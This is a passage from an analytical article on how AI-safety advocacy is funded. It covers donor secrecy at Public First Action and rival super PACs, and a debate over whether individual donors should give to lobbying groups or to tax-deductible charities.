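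Anthropic had given $20 million at the start and nothing since, according to someone Axios described as familiar with the matter. Other donors had therefore given more than $60 million. The organizers credited the latest surge in donations to anger at rival super PACs, which were spending against candidates who favour AI regulation. Organizers would be expected to say this, but one donor gave a similar reason. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 to one of the linked super PACs, told Transformer that the industry's political spending had motivated him.

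Transformer had criticized Public First Action in April for hiding where its money came from. A 501(c)(4) organization doesn't have to name its donors, so when it gives to a super PAC, the super PAC names only the organization. At least $5.5 million had reached the super PACs this way. None of it could have been Anthropic's, because Anthropic had specified that its gift must not influence federal elections.

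Transformer found this ironic because Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. Leading the Future, the rival super PAC, named all its donors, including an OpenAI co-founder and the investment firm a16z. But it also funds a 501(c)(4) organization, Build American AI, which almost certainly has other donors whose names aren't public. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors, and Cohen told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

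The arrangement can leave voters unable to see who is paying to influence them, even if it is standard. Transformer acknowledged that secrecy about AI models could do more harm than secrecy about donors, but a group that asks companies for openness is easy to criticize if it hides its own funding. Donors may have good reasons to want privacy. An AI company employee, for example, could support regulation this way without their employer finding out.

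Charities can also keep donors' names private, so a donor doesn't need a lobbying group to stay anonymous. MIRI, for example, hasn't said who gave it $2.9 million in January 2026. A 501(c)(4) organization matters for anonymity mainly when the money is for elections, which a charity can't support at all.

### Should donors move their money to lobbying groups?

The forum post argued that individual donors should fund lobbying because safety research achieves little unless companies use it, and companies under competitive pressure won't reliably use it unless the law makes them. Laws could also slow AI development and give researchers more time. But the industry was spending far more on lobbying than safety groups were. Most foundations and donor-advised funds couldn't pay for much lobbying, and funders such as Coefficient Giving were worried about their reputations, which left individuals to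 fill the gap.

The author compared more than $100 million of industry lobbying in 2025 with the CAIS Action Fund's $310,000. Industry does have far more lobbyists. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied the federal government on AI at least once that year, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, and said the vast majority represented corporate interests. But the comparison exaggerates the gap, because some of those lobbyists may have worked on AI only briefly, and the $310,000 leaves out every other safety group, as well as state lobbying and advertising.

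The author also listed recent defeats. A bill that would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling to certain other countries passed the Senate but died in negotiations with the House, after Nvidia lobbied against it. The government also loosened its limits on selling AI chips to China. These cases are consistent with the industry buying the policies it wanted. But a donor needs to know how often a few million dollars more on the other side would have changed the result, and these cases don't show that.

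Dickens objected that advocacy charities were short of money too. The author conceded that the difference between research and advocacy mattered more than legal form, but still thought legal form was useful shorthand for donors because it shows who else can give. The author expected donations to make the most difference at lobbying groups, except perhaps for donations to politicians and political committees, which might make more.

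The groups' finances mostly support Dickens. PauseAI US is a charity and CAIP was a 501(c)(4) organization, and both struggled to raise money. Public First Action and Americans for Responsible Innovation are also 501(c)(4) organizations, but each has raised millions. The CAIS charity had nearly three times the Action Fund's income in 2024, but it also did research, so the difference can't be attributed to legal form alone.

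Some direct evidence supports the author's side. When Open Philanthropy turned CAIP down, it said donors to such groups were scarce partly because their gifts weren't tax-deductible. The lack of a deduction can't explain CAIP's collapse, since CAIP had found donors easily the year before with the same legal form, but it may have made those donors harder to replace.

The two also discussed whether lobbying does more good than other advocacy, which matters more to donors than legal form, but neither was sure. The author guessed that direct lobbying was underfunded for what it could achieve, partly because it is so hard to fund. Dickens pointed out that lobbying is opaque, so outsiders struggle to tell which groups are good at it. CAIP, for example, refused to name the congressional offices that had accepted its edits. A donor who can't judge the work has little basis for deciding that a lobbying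 group will do 1.5 times as much good with each dollar.

Donors can sometimes support lobbying without giving up the tax deduction. If a charity hasn't used up its lobbying allowance, a deductible gift can pay for some lobbying, provided the donor doesn't set it aside for that purpose. This works only on a small scale, but it would be enough for a charity that mainly wants to brief officials and occasionally back a bill. Donors who want to pay for a large lobbying team or advertisements for a bill need to give to a 501(c)(4) organization.

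The post also cited an estimate by Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, that gifts to politicians and political committees do about five times as much good as gifts to the best lobbying groups. The author hadn't checked the estimate and thought it depended heavily on timing and the particular race. Foreigners without US permanent residency can't make these political gifts. Donors' names become public, and a donation can embarrass the candidate. The author thought support from Bankman-Fried had probably hurt congressional candidate Carrick Flynn.

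Dickens wasn't sure that advocacy would still be short of money a year later. The shortage seems to have already eased for election work, given Public First Action's $80 million. For other advocacy, much may depend on where AI company employees put their shares. If most of the shares go into donor-advised funds, a group's legal form will matter more than it did when Dickens wrote, because charities like MIRI will be able to ask for that money and ControlAI mostly won't.
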